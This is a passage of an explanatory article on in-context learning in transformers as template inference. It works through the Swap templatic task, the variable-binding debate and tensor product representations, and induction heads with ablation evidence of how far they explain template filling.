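# In-Context Learning in Transformers as Template Inference

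## What does it mean for one example to define a mapping?

In in-context learning, a language model carries out a task shown in its prompt without changing its weights. For example, a user writes a question with its answer, then a second question, and the model answers the second by following the pattern of the first pair. People now use this for many everyday tasks, such as translating a phrase or reformatting a list of names.

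One account of this ability is that the model infers a template from the worked pair. A template is a pattern of fixed symbols and open slots that links the question's form to the answer's form. The symbol or string that occupies a slot in a particular question or answer is the slot's filler. On this account, the model then takes the fillers from the new question and writes them into the slots of the new answer. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives a fully explicit version of the account.

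### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. A sampling program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. A model therefore processes an example in its prompt as part of predicting the next token.

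At each token position, the network keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time, while attention heads carry information between positions. Attention heads matter most here because filling a template mostly means moving symbols from one position to another.

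An attention head works by matching. Write $h_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head has learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ that turn each such vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j .$$

The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

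$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix, which maps the average to a vector the head can add to the residual stream. The queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, and the values contain the information the head retrieves from those positions. The exponential concentrates the weight fairly sharply on the highest-scoring positions. If one earlier position has a scaled score of 4 and the only other candidate has a score of 0, the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so the head in effect copies from the higher-scoring position. A head whose queries and keys encode "same symbol as this one" will fetch information from earlier copies of the current symbol. Induction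 heads, which predict that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again, rely on this kind of matching.

Researchers use two standard interventions to learn what a trained model's components do. In activation patching, they replace an internal activation with the corresponding one from another prompt and check whether the output changes. In ablation, they remove a component's output and check what the model can no longer do.

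### In-context learning since GPT-3

In-context learning became a research subject with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters. The paper compared zero-shot prompts, which gave the model an instruction in plain English and no demonstration, with one-shot prompts, which gave it a single demonstration, and few-shot prompts, which gave it as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Few-shot performance rose faster with model size than zero-shot performance did, so larger models seemed to make better use of demonstrations.

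A demonstration can improve a model's performance without defining the task. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, GPT-3 had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with reference answers, out of 100) of 81.5 with no demonstration, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. Evidently the model could already do most of the task from its training and the instruction, and the first example did little more than confirm the format.

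Later works describe few-shot prompts in similar terms. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, treats a few-shot prompt as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) interprets in-context learning in general as a form of pattern completion. These descriptions are surely right, but they don't specify what kind of thing the pattern is. The template account does, so testing it requires tasks in which the example alone determines the mapping. GPT-3's original evaluation included no such pure template-filling tasks, and most of its tasks depended on the meaning of the text, as Smolensky and colleagues point out.

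### A template in English, and one in nonsense

Their opening illustration is a small piece of grammar. The prompt's worked question is "the program was translated by a compiler", and its answer is "translated ( a compiler , the program )". This turns an English passive into the notation of predicate logic, with the verb first, then the one who acts, then the thing acted on. The new question is "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". Language models can continue with "chased ( a small black cat , my big dog )", which is what anyone gets who has seen the template

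$$x \text{ was } V \text{ by } y \;\mapsto\; V \,(\, y \,,\, x \,)$$

and has filled it with $x$ = "my big dog", $V$ = "chased" and $y$ = "a small black cat". Leaving out the punctuation, the answer's form is just $V\,y\,x$. The words "was" and "by" stay put in both questions. They are delimiters: symbols that stay the same in the example and the new case and mark where slots begin and end.

The fillers are strings of varying length. "The program" has two words and "my big dog" has three, so no rule of the form "move the sixth word to the front" will work. Applying the mapping requires finding where each filler starts and stops.

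A model that gets this right might not be using the template. It was trained on an enormous amount of English, no doubt including a good deal about passives, agents and logical notation. The prompt `Q twice x A x x Q twice a A` shows the difficulty in its simplest form. Here `Q` and `A` mark the start of a question and an answer, and the expected continuation is `a a`. A model could produce this by copying the pattern or by using the meaning of "twice" it learned in training.

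So Smolensky and colleagues alter the word. If the prompt is `Q thrice x A x x Q thrice a A`, the template still calls for `a a`, while English calls for `a a a`, and the two explanations come apart. Replace the word by `GBq3` and English has nothing to offer either way. The same reasoning leads them to use random symbols throughout. One of their prompts has as its template

`Q ∼ x ) y $ { z , + u % v` ↦ `A u $ x / v * y .`

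where each of the five letters stands for a string of random two-letter words. The answer puts the fourth filler first, then the first, the fifth and the second, drops the third, and adds punctuation of its own. No text in any training corpus is likely to have taught a model that particular rearrangement.

Meaningless symbols also keep the test focused on whether a network can manipulate symbols by their form alone. The last part of this section discusses the old doubt that neural networks can do this. Much research on in-context learning uses prompts such as "Q France A Paris Q Spain A", or pairs of numbers related by a hidden linear rule. Success on these prompts does little to settle the doubt, because neural networks have long been known to be good at following associations and fitting numerical functions.

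Ordinary language use mixes formal patterns with meaning at every step, as Smolensky and colleagues acknowledge, so a result about random symbols covers only the formal part. This limitation seems reasonable to accept, because using random symbols lets us know what a correct answer is evidence of.

### The Templatic Generation Task

Smolensky and colleagues formalize this in section 4 of the 2024 preprint as a class of problems called the Templatic Generation Task. A prompt consists of an example, which is a worked question-answer pair, and a cue, which is a new question for the model to answer. Each has a question region that opens with the reserved symbol `Q` and an answer region that opens with the reserved symbol `A`. The cue's answer region contains only the `A`, and the model has to supply the rest.

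Within a region, delimiters alternate with slots, which the paper calls constituent fields. The opening `Q` or `A` counts as the first delimiter. Delimiters stay the same throughout the prompt. Slots have one set of fillers in the example and another in the cue, but within each question-answer pair, a slot has the same filler in the question and the answer. The cue's question has the same sequence of delimiters and slots as the example's question, and the answer to be generated must have the same sequence as the example's answer.

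That leaves one thing to specify, namely which question slot supplies each answer slot. The preprint does this with a map $\varphi$ from positions in the answer to positions in the question: if $\varphi(i) = j$, the $i$-th slot of the answer repeats the filler of the $j$-th slot of the question. Write $e_1, \dots, e_n$ for the fillers in the example's question, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for those in the cue, $D_1, D_2, \dots$ for the delimiters inside the question and $G_1, G_2, \dots$ for those inside the answer. If the answer has $m$ slots, the whole arrangement is

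$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{example question:} &\quad \texttt{Q}\;\; e_1\; D_1\; e_2\; D_2 \cdots e_n \\
\text{example answer:} &\quad \texttt{A}\;\; e_{\varphi(1)}\; G_1\; e_{\varphi(2)}\; G_2 \cdots e_{\varphi(m)} \\
\text{cue:} &\quad \texttt{Q}\;\; c_1\; D_1\; c_2\; D_2 \cdots c_n\;\; \texttt{A} \\
\text{correct continuation:} &\quad c_{\varphi(1)}\; G_1\; c_{\varphi(2)}\; G_2 \cdots c_{\varphi(m)}
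\end{aligned}
$$

with the option of one more delimiter at the end of a question or an answer. For the passive sentence the question slots are $x$, $V$ and $y$ in that order, and the answer takes them in the order $V$, $y$, $x$, so $\varphi(1)=2$, $\varphi(2)=3$ and $\varphi(3)=1$.

The map may skip question slots. In one line from the dataset that accompanies the paper, the example question is `oy xf kq be '? jp`, its answer is `jp = .`, and the cue is `jf ty zu np '? cx`. The correct continuation is `cx = .`, so $\varphi(1)=2$ and the first slot's filler is dropped. The equals sign and the full stop are delimiters that occur only in the answer. The map may not use a question slot more than once, because no slot may appear twice in a region. Counting only answers with at least one slot, this leaves four possible maps for a question with two slots and 64 for a question with four. The example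 has to determine which of these maps applies and which symbols are delimiters.

The paper's running case is a task named Swap. Its prompt opens with the example

`Q B C V D E A D E V B C`

and goes straight on to the cue

`Q F G V J K L A`

for which the correct continuation is `J K L V F G`. The template is `Q x V y` ↦ `A y V x`. In Swap the letter `V` is a delimiter, whereas in the passive template it stood for a slot. Sorting the prompt and its continuation by role gives:

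| Region | Opening symbol | First filler | Delimiter | Second filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example question | `Q` | `B C` (slot 1) | `V` | `D E` (slot 2) |
| Example answer | `A` | `D E` (slot 2) | `V` | `B C` (slot 1) |
| Cue question | `Q` | `F G` (slot 1) | `V` | `J K L` (slot 2) |
| Continuation | `A` | `J K L` (slot 2) | `V` | `F G` (slot 1) |

So $\varphi(1)=2$ and $\varphi(2)=1$. The alphabetical runs make the example easier to read, but any distinct symbols would work. Swap resembles changing a passive sentence into an active one, where "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "a compiler translated the program" and the two noun phrases switch places around the verb.

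A cruder rule, which outputs the fourth, fifth, third, first and second symbols of the question in that order, also fits the example. It fails on the cue's question, `F G V J K L`, because the second filler is one symbol longer than in the example. The rule gives `J K V F G` and drops the `L`. A successful procedure must treat `J K L` as a unit because of its position relative to `V`.

### Why one example is enough

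A single question-answer pair never logically determines a mapping. The pair in Swap fits the rule "answer `D E V B C` whatever the question", and countless others. One example can define a mapping only relative to a restricted class of candidates, and which mapping it defines, if any, depends on how the class is restricted.

Numerical tasks make a useful comparison. Smolensky and colleagues describe experiments in which Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to infer functions from prompts with 20 to 40 examples, each with a 20-dimensional input. A linear function of 20 inputs has 20 unknown coefficients, so fixing them takes 20 independent examples even when the data contain no noise. Templates are different. In the Templatic Generation Task a single example determines the correct continuation, whatever the number of slots. This is a consequence of the task's rules, and one can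 follow it step by step with the Swap prompt:

1. The reserved symbols `Q` and `A` divide the prompt into its regions.
2. `V` occurs in both questions, so it must be a delimiter. Question delimiters always recur in the cue, while the cue's fillers may not share symbols with the fillers in the example's question.
3. Delimiters separate slots, so each unbroken run of other symbols in a question is one filler. The example has `B C` and `D E`; the cue has `F G` and `J K L`.
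4. The questions have the same sequence of slots, so `F G` belongs to slot 1 and `J K L` to slot 2.
5. In the example's answer, `D E` and `B C` match fillers from the question. No symbol may belong to two different slots or delimiters, so these must be copies, and their order gives $\varphi$. Whatever else the answer contains is fixed, which here means the `V`.

Substituting the cue's fillers gives `J K L V F G`, with nothing left to choose.

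Without the rules, one example can be ambiguous. In `Q a a A a Q b c A`, the question has two slots and both contain `a`. The answer `a` might be a copy of either one, so the continuation might be `b` or `c`. The repeated symbol causes the ambiguity. Adding a delimiter, as in `Q a + a A a Q b + c A`, leaves the same two options. If the second `a` is also changed to `d`, as in `Q a + d A a Q b + c A`, the continuation can only be `b`. The task therefore forbids any symbol from occurring twice in the same region.

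Adjacent slots cause a different problem. In `Q p q A q + p Q r s t A`, the example seems to swap two fillers, but the cue doesn't show whether its first filler ends after `r` or after `s`. Since fillers may have any length, the continuation could be `s t + r` or `t + r s`. Questions therefore need delimiters between their slots. Requiring delimiters in answers too looks stricter than necessary, because the question has already shown where the fillers begin and end. Under this requirement, the passive example "V ( y , x )" fits the formal task, but "V y x", which has no delimiters between its three slots, apparently does not.

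The shortest case, `Q k A k Q m A`, is also the most troublesome because it has two readings. The answer might repeat whatever the question contained, so the continuation would be `m`. Or `k` could be a constant that answers every question, so the continuation would be `k`. The ban on repeating a symbol within a region doesn't decide between these readings, because the two occurrences of `k` are in different regions. A stronger form of the rule does. When Smolensky and colleagues justify the steps of their parsing procedure, they restate the rule as a ban on any symbol appearing in more than one type of slot or delimiter. The `k` in the question is a filler, since `m` replaces it in the cue. Under the stronger rule, the `k` in the answer must also be a filler, so `m` is the only correct continuation.

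Most people would probably answer `m` without being given a rule. But a model that answered `k` would not be making a logical error, because it would be starting from a different class of candidate mappings. A second example can replace the rule, since `Q k A k Q n A n Q m A` rules out the constant reading. Extra examples can therefore partly substitute for restrictions on the class, which suggests one reason why several demonstrations might help a model even when one is enough in principle. The preprint also says that further examples are logically unnecessary here but may help trained models.

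The ban on repeated symbols, which the preprint describes as provisional and as a way to simplify matching and copying strings, rules out "the program was translated by the compiler", because "the" occurs twice. The rules also exclude one of the paper's own illustrations, "Twice x" ↦ "x x", because a slot may not appear twice in a region and the answer uses $x$ twice. (In terms of the map, $\varphi(1)$ and $\varphi(2)$ would both equal 1.) This example still determines the mapping, since anyone who sees `x x` can tell that the answer doubles the filler, and `a a` is the only sensible continuation. But doubling makes it harder to keep one's place while writing, because a writer who looks only at the last symbol written cannot tell the first `x` from the second.

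The passive sentence has a subtler problem. Its fillers, "a compiler" in the example and "a small black cat" in the cue, share the word "a", which the preprint's grammar forbids. Under a strict reading of the grammar, "a" is a delimiter, so the template is different: "by a" is fixed, and the last slot holds only "compiler" or "small black cat". Filling this second template still gives "chased ( a small black cat , my big dog )". Because both templates fit the prompt and give the same continuation, a correct answer need not show which template produced it or where the model drew the boundaries. Finding that out requires varying the cue or looking inside the network.

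### The dispute over variable binding

Filling a slot is an instance of what computer scientists and psychologists call variable binding, in which a variable, such as slot 1, takes a value, such as `F G`, and holds it until it is used. This takes one line in a conventional programming language. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether neural networks can do it, which is why they are interested in a task as simple as Swap.

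Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known case against neural networks in 1988. They held that thought requires representations built from parts and operations sensitive to how those parts fit together, and that neural models are therefore unsuited to describing the mind at the cognitive level. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) sets out the argument in detail. The main evidence was systematicity. A person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This seems easy to explain if the mind stores thoughts as structures with one place for the lover and another for the beloved, but a network of weighted connections could have one ability without the other. Gary Marcus raised a related objection in 2001, arguing that such networks could not bind variables to values.

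For example, suppose a network represents John by the vector $(1,0)$ and Mary by $(0,1)$, and represents a thought as the sum of its participants' vectors. Then "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both become $(1,1)$, which preserves who is involved but not who loves whom.

Paul Smolensky, who would later lead the work on templates, proposed a remedy in papers of 1987 and 1990. Give each role a vector as well, multiply each filler by the vector of its role, and add up the products. The multiplication is the tensor (or outer) product, which turns two vectors into a matrix, and the result is known as a tensor product representation. With role vectors $r_1 = (1,0)$ for the lover and $r_2 = (1,1)$ for the beloved, the two thoughts become

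$$
\text{John loves Mary: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
\text{Mary loves John: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},
$$

which are different. The network can also get the fillers back. For each role there is a second vector, its dual, whose dot product with that role's own vector is 1 and with every other role's vector is 0. For the lover the dual is $(1,-1)$. Multiplying the first matrix by it subtracts the bottom row from the top row and leaves $(1,0)$, which is John; the second matrix gives $(0,1)$, which is Mary. In general, for roles $r_i$ with fillers $f_i$ and duals $r_i^{+}$,

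$$
T = \sum_i r_i \otimes f_i, \qquad r_i^{+}\, T = f_i ,
$$

and the recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, as Smolensky and colleagues explain in the appendices to the journal article. All of this is ordinary vector arithmetic, of a kind that networks perform anyway. For Swap the roles could be slot 1 and slot 2, with `F G` and `J K L` suitably encoded as their fillers.

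This shows that a network *can* bind variables. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply to any such construction that the network merely implements a classical symbolic system and adds nothing to the explanation of thought. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin also objected that one can wire a network to be systematic, but can just as well wire it not to be. In their phrase, quoted in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the theory is "absolutely indifferent" between the two. If systematicity is a law of thought, an architecture that merely permits it does not explain it. Smolensky rejected the pessimistic conclusion about networks, but according to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), he fully accepted that it takes considerable ingenuity to get from a connectionist architecture what a symbolic one provides almost automatically.

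The charge of indifference may also apply to classical architectures, however. Kenneth Aizawa considered a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) that works with the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its representations are clearly built from parts, but its program need not form every combination of them. Aizawa concluded that compositional representations do not entail systematicity. If he is right, neither kind of architecture explains systematicity by itself, and both sides need to explain why minds (or trained networks) end up systematic.

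The Templatic Generation Task follows fairly directly from this argument. By the 2024 preprint's count, Swap uses 11 of 13 basic properties of symbolic computation, among them moving a string as a unit, binding a role to a filler, and branching according to structure. It leaves out recursion, where a structure contains another of its own type, and combining several templates learned from separate examples. Smolensky and colleagues build by hand a transformer that performs the task, and they say their result concerns what transformers can compute, not what they learn. The construction is a good answer to the claim that networks cannot bind variables at all. It does not answer the objection from indifference, because a transformer with other weights would fail at Swap, and the construction does not show which weights training will find.

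## What do induction heads do, and where do they fall short?

To fill a template, a model has to copy symbols from the question into the answer. The best-understood copying mechanism in trained language models is the induction head, which repeats whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described these heads, in models with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. Induction heads are still a standard example of a mechanism inside a language model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes three separate case studies of them.

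### A circuit of two heads

An induction head relies on an earlier attention head. Take the sequence `A B C A B`, where `A` is an ordinary symbol and not the marker that opens an answer. The pattern suggests that `C` comes next. To predict it, a head at the final `B` has to attend to the `C` in position 3. That `C` is the right token to copy because a `B` comes just before it, but an attention score depends only on the residual streams at the two positions it compares. So the earlier head first has to move information about each token to the position after it.

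This earlier head, called the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream, in dimensions separate from those that encode the current token. Position 3 then encodes both its own token, `C`, and its predecessor, `B`. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token and its keys from the stored predecessor tokens. At the final `B`, the query matches the key at position 3, and the head copies that position's own token, `C`.

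| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `A` | `B` | `C` | `A` | `B` |
| Recorded predecessor | none | `A` | `B` | `C` | `A` |
| Position whose record matches the token | none yet | none yet | none yet | 2 | 3 |
| Token the induction head copies | nothing | nothing | nothing | `B` | `C` |

If the model appends the `C`, the current token becomes `C`, whose match is at position 4, and the head copies `A`. The model can keep repeating the sequence this way for as long as it runs.

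The algebra is short. Write $e(t_j)$ for the encoding of the token at position $j$, and $P$ for the matrix through which the previous-token head adds its record. Leaving out everything else in the residual stream, position $j$ contains

$$h_j = e(t_j) + P\, e(t_{j-1})$$

after the first head has acted. The induction head's score for position $j$, as computed at position $i$, then includes the term

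$$e(t_i)^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K P\; e(t_{j-1}) .$$

If training makes this term large when $t_i$ and $t_{j-1}$ are the same token and small otherwise, the head will attend to the tokens that immediately follow earlier copies of the current token. Its values carry the other part of $h_j$, the encoding $e(t_j)$. The copied token therefore determines what the head outputs but doesn't affect where it attends.

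The circuit needs one head to prepare the keys for another, so it cannot form in an ordinary single-layer transformer. A head in such a model can raise the probability of a token that appeared earlier, but it cannot take into account what came before that token.

The circuit doesn't depend on which tokens are involved. Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. When a head found no match, it attended to a special token at the start of the text and had almost no effect. So an induction head applies one operation to arbitrary symbols, which is a small part of what critics doubted neural networks could do.

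Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported signs of a second circuit in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. Researchers usually identify induction heads by what they do, partly because the circuit can vary and partly because it is hard to trace in large models.

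The usual test for an induction head is its prefix-matching score. The experimenter repeats a sequence of random tokens and measures how much attention the head gives, from each token, to the tokens that followed earlier copies of it. In `A B C A B`, the score is the average of the attention weights from position 4 to position 2 and from position 5 to position 3. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.85. Random tokens prevent a head from scoring well by relying on which words commonly go together. Olsson and colleagues also required that the head raise the probability of the token it attends to, because a head can attend to a token without copying it.

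### The jump during training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning broadly, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The improvement is the difference in loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A difference of 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

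They followed 34 models through training. The difference started below 0.15 nats, jumped to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. This happened in models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed abruptly in the same window. The one-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no jump.

Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They replaced each key with a learned blend of itself and the key before it:

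$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\, k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a trainable number for each head and $\sigma$ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's job without a previous-token head. With blended keys, one-layer models did make the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than before. Ablations pointed the same way. In small models without feed-forward blocks, almost all of the measured in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

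The researchers rated their evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium but still causal for small models with feed-forward blocks. For large models, they rated it as medium and only correlational because they had run no ablations on them. As a rival explanation, they suggested that other circuits combining heads from different layers might form during the same window, and that in a large model these circuits could together matter more than induction heads.

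The measure is also too broad to isolate template learning, because a model can get better at predicting a text as it goes along just by picking up the names in it. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, most of the changes during the jump involved repeated tokens. The models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". This error matters for templates because a familiar delimiter regularly comes before a new filler.

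### What removing the heads does

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) directly tested prompts with worked examples on two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored the heads by repeating a sequence of 50 random tokens four times and averaging the results over five such sequences. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scores reached 0.98.

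They then ablated the top 1% or 3% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary text. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In one task, Repetition, the model had to label letter sequences as "Foo" if they repeated a pair, like `X H X H`, and as "Bar" if they were random. In another, it had to distinguish fruit-animal pairs, such as "grape shark", from furniture-profession pairs, such as "couch soldier". The table shows the percentage of correct labels after ten examples, where guessing would give 50.

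| Task and model | Intact | 1% induction heads ablated | 1% random heads ablated | 3% induction heads ablated | 3% random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repetition, InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

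In Llama-3-8B, 1% of the heads is only about ten, yet ablating that many induction heads removed most of the model's ability to do the Repetition task. The larger model showed the same effects, but milder. Natural-language tasks gave similar results. When the task was to judge whether sentences are subjective, ablating 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads cut the benefit of having ten examples by 63.8% for induction heads, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

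Ablating a head removes everything it does, including things unrelated to induction. So Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. For Repetition in Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention pattern in 1% of heads lowered accuracy to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% from full ablation. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it in 3% of heads lowered accuracy to 61.2%, further than full ablation did (72.5%). Crosbie and Shutova take this to mean that the heads depend on the pattern. Another possible explanation is that a blocked head's attention weights must still sum to one, so the head copies something irrelevant instead.

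Later experiments extend the finding to other material. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was given the task of recalling a list in order, and it went from one item to the next with probability 0.98. Ablating 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns text into speech after hearing examples. Ablating the model's top induction heads completely removed its in-context learning.

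Removing only a few heads can have much weaker effects. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) ablated only the top induction head in each of eight small open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and measured how well the models still completed copied sequences. These heads had induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978, whereas a random head would score about 0.011. Yet losing the top head did significantly more damage than losing a random one in only three of the models.

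Saldaña Ulloa also removed the feed-forward block, or MLP, from the same layer. In five of the eight models, this did more damage than removing the head. In Pythia-70M, removing the block changed the copying measure by 2.16, while removing the head changed it by 1.41. Removing the head did more damage in the other three models, which were the same three in which the head clearly mattered. A feed-forward block is much larger than one head and affects every position, so the damage from removing it doesn't show that it does any copying. But the damage does suggest that copying in a full transformer relies on more than the two heads in the circuit diagram.

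Redundancy probably explains much of the rest. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of what the model gained from repetition. The losses were smallest in the medium and large versions of GPT-2, where other heads apparently compensated. The list-recall experiment is also consistent with redundancy. Ablating one head made little difference, and the effects of ablating induction heads and random heads differed clearly only when about ten or more heads were ablated.

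Together, the ablations are good evidence that trained models need their induction heads, as a group, for many in-context tasks, but weaker evidence about whether those heads are enough. As Crosbie and Shutova point out, an ablation cannot show that the ablated part is the only one that matters, and other components, such as the heads that produce function vectors, may also contribute. Their tasks also only required the model to choose between a few labels, whereas Swap requires it to write an answer several symbols long from new material.

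### A literal induction head on Swap

Suppose a model had to do Swap using only a literal induction head, which matches and copies tokens exactly. The example is `Q B C V D E A D E V B C`, the cue after it is `Q F G V J K L A`, and the correct continuation is `J K L V F G`. To make the task easier for the head, we supply the correct answer so far at every step, regardless of what the head predicted earlier.

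| Current symbol | What came after it earlier | Correct next symbol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A` | `D` | `J` | wrong |
| `J` | `K` | `K` | right |
| `K` | `L` | `L` | right |
| `L` | `A` | `V` | wrong |
| `V` | `D`, `B` and `J` | `F` | wrong |
| `F` | `G` | `G` | right |

The head correctly predicts `K`, `L` and `G`, three of the six symbols. After `A` it copies `D`, the first symbol of the example's answer. After `L` it copies `A`, because `L` was the last symbol of the cue's question. `V` has occurred three times, so the head divides its attention among the three symbols that followed it, none of which is `F`. This is the "Mrs Potter" error again.

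Better ways of choosing among the matches don't help. Preferring the most recent `V` gives `J`. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, that some heads match on the last two tokens instead of one. But the pair `L V` has not occurred before, so these heads have nothing to match.

The result follows from the rules of the task and not from this particular prompt. A symbol inside one of the cue's fillers has occurred exactly once before, in the cue's question, with the rest of its filler after it. If the fillers in the answer have lengths $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$, the head is therefore sure to get

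$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} (\ell_i - 1)$$

symbols right, namely every symbol of each filler except the first. For Swap this is $(3-1)+(2-1)=3$. With one-symbol fillers, the head would get nothing right. With two fillers of ten symbols each, it would get 18 symbols out of 21, or 86%, and still not have swapped anything. So a model's share of correct symbols can be a very misleading measure of whether it has applied a template. The share of answers that are correct from beginning to end is a much better one.

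Whether the head can do better than this depends on the order of the slots. If the example's answer had repeated its question, the correct continuation would be `F G V J K L`. A head that copies from the most recent match would miss only the opening `F`. After `G` it would copy `V`, and after `V` it would copy `J`, because the cue's question already has the tokens in the required order. In Swap, the example shows that the order must change, but the literal head cannot use that information.

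Being given the correct prefix also helped the head. Without it, the head begins with `D` and bases its next prediction on that mistake. If it always uses the longest match, it produces `D E V B C`, which is a copy of the example's answer.

A literal induction head can therefore continue a filler but cannot choose which filler comes next. Smolensky and colleagues make the same distinction between the two operations in their procedure for writing the answer. They identify ContField, which continues a field, with what an induction head does, and they describe NextField, which starts the next field, as considerably more abstract.

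This division of labour is compatible with the ablation results. A model that lost `K`, `L` and `G` would get every Swap answer wrong, even if other components had chosen the slots correctly. So if ablating induction heads ruined a model's performance on templates, that would not show that those heads had inferred the template.

### Looser matching

Induction heads in trained models don't rely only on exact token matches. Scherlis tested this in small two-layer models by replacing an induction head's attention scores with simple rules and measuring how much of the head's effect on the loss remained. A rule based on exact one-token matches recovered about 65% of the effect, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained. Scherlis also found that the heads' copying included some fuzzy matching of tokens with similar meanings.

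A literal induction head completes `[A][B] … [A]` with `[B]`. In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that behave much more loosely, completing `[A*][B*] … [A]` with `[B]`, where the starred tokens only resemble the unstarred ones. One head with a high prefix-matching score on random tokens also helped with translation between English, French and German. It attended to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation came next, even where word order differed between the languages.

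Another head came closer to following a rule. Olsson and colleagues wrote lines of text that each contained two words, a colon and a number. The number depended on which of four combinations of categories the words belonged to, such as a month and an animal. At the colon, a head that matched only identical tokens would match every earlier colon equally, so if the four kinds of line were equally common, only about a quarter of its attention would go to the right number. This head gave about 65% of its attention to correct positions. For example, at the end of "January bird" it attended mainly to the line with "April fish" and not to the one with "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with the new line.

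Crosbie and Shutova's word pairs also require matching by category. A new pair such as "mango shark" never came with an example that also used "mango", so the model could not match on the exact fruit. Llama-3-8B's highest-scoring induction head attended from the end of the word "grape" to words that had followed other fruits. They observed this only on sample prompts, but the ablation results make it more credible that such matching contributes to the answer.

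All of these looser matches use similarities that the model learned in training. The words "mangoes" and "grapes" appear in the same sorts of training sentences, so the model's encodings of them are presumably alike. But nothing in training makes a random symbol like `F` resemble `B` more than `D`. `F` and `B` share only a role in this prompt, since each is the first symbol of slot 1. To fill a template, then, a looser induction head would have to match on roles.

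The three failures on Swap show what this involves:

- After `A`, the head should match the `A` that opened the example's answer. The symbol after it is `D`, but the head should copy only `D`'s role, which is "first symbol of slot 2". In the cue, the symbol with that role is `J`.
- After `L`, it should match the `E` in the example's answer, because both symbols end slot 2. Counting symbols would not find this match, since `L` is the third symbol of its filler and `E` is the second. A `V` comes after `E`, and as a delimiter it can go into the new answer unchanged.
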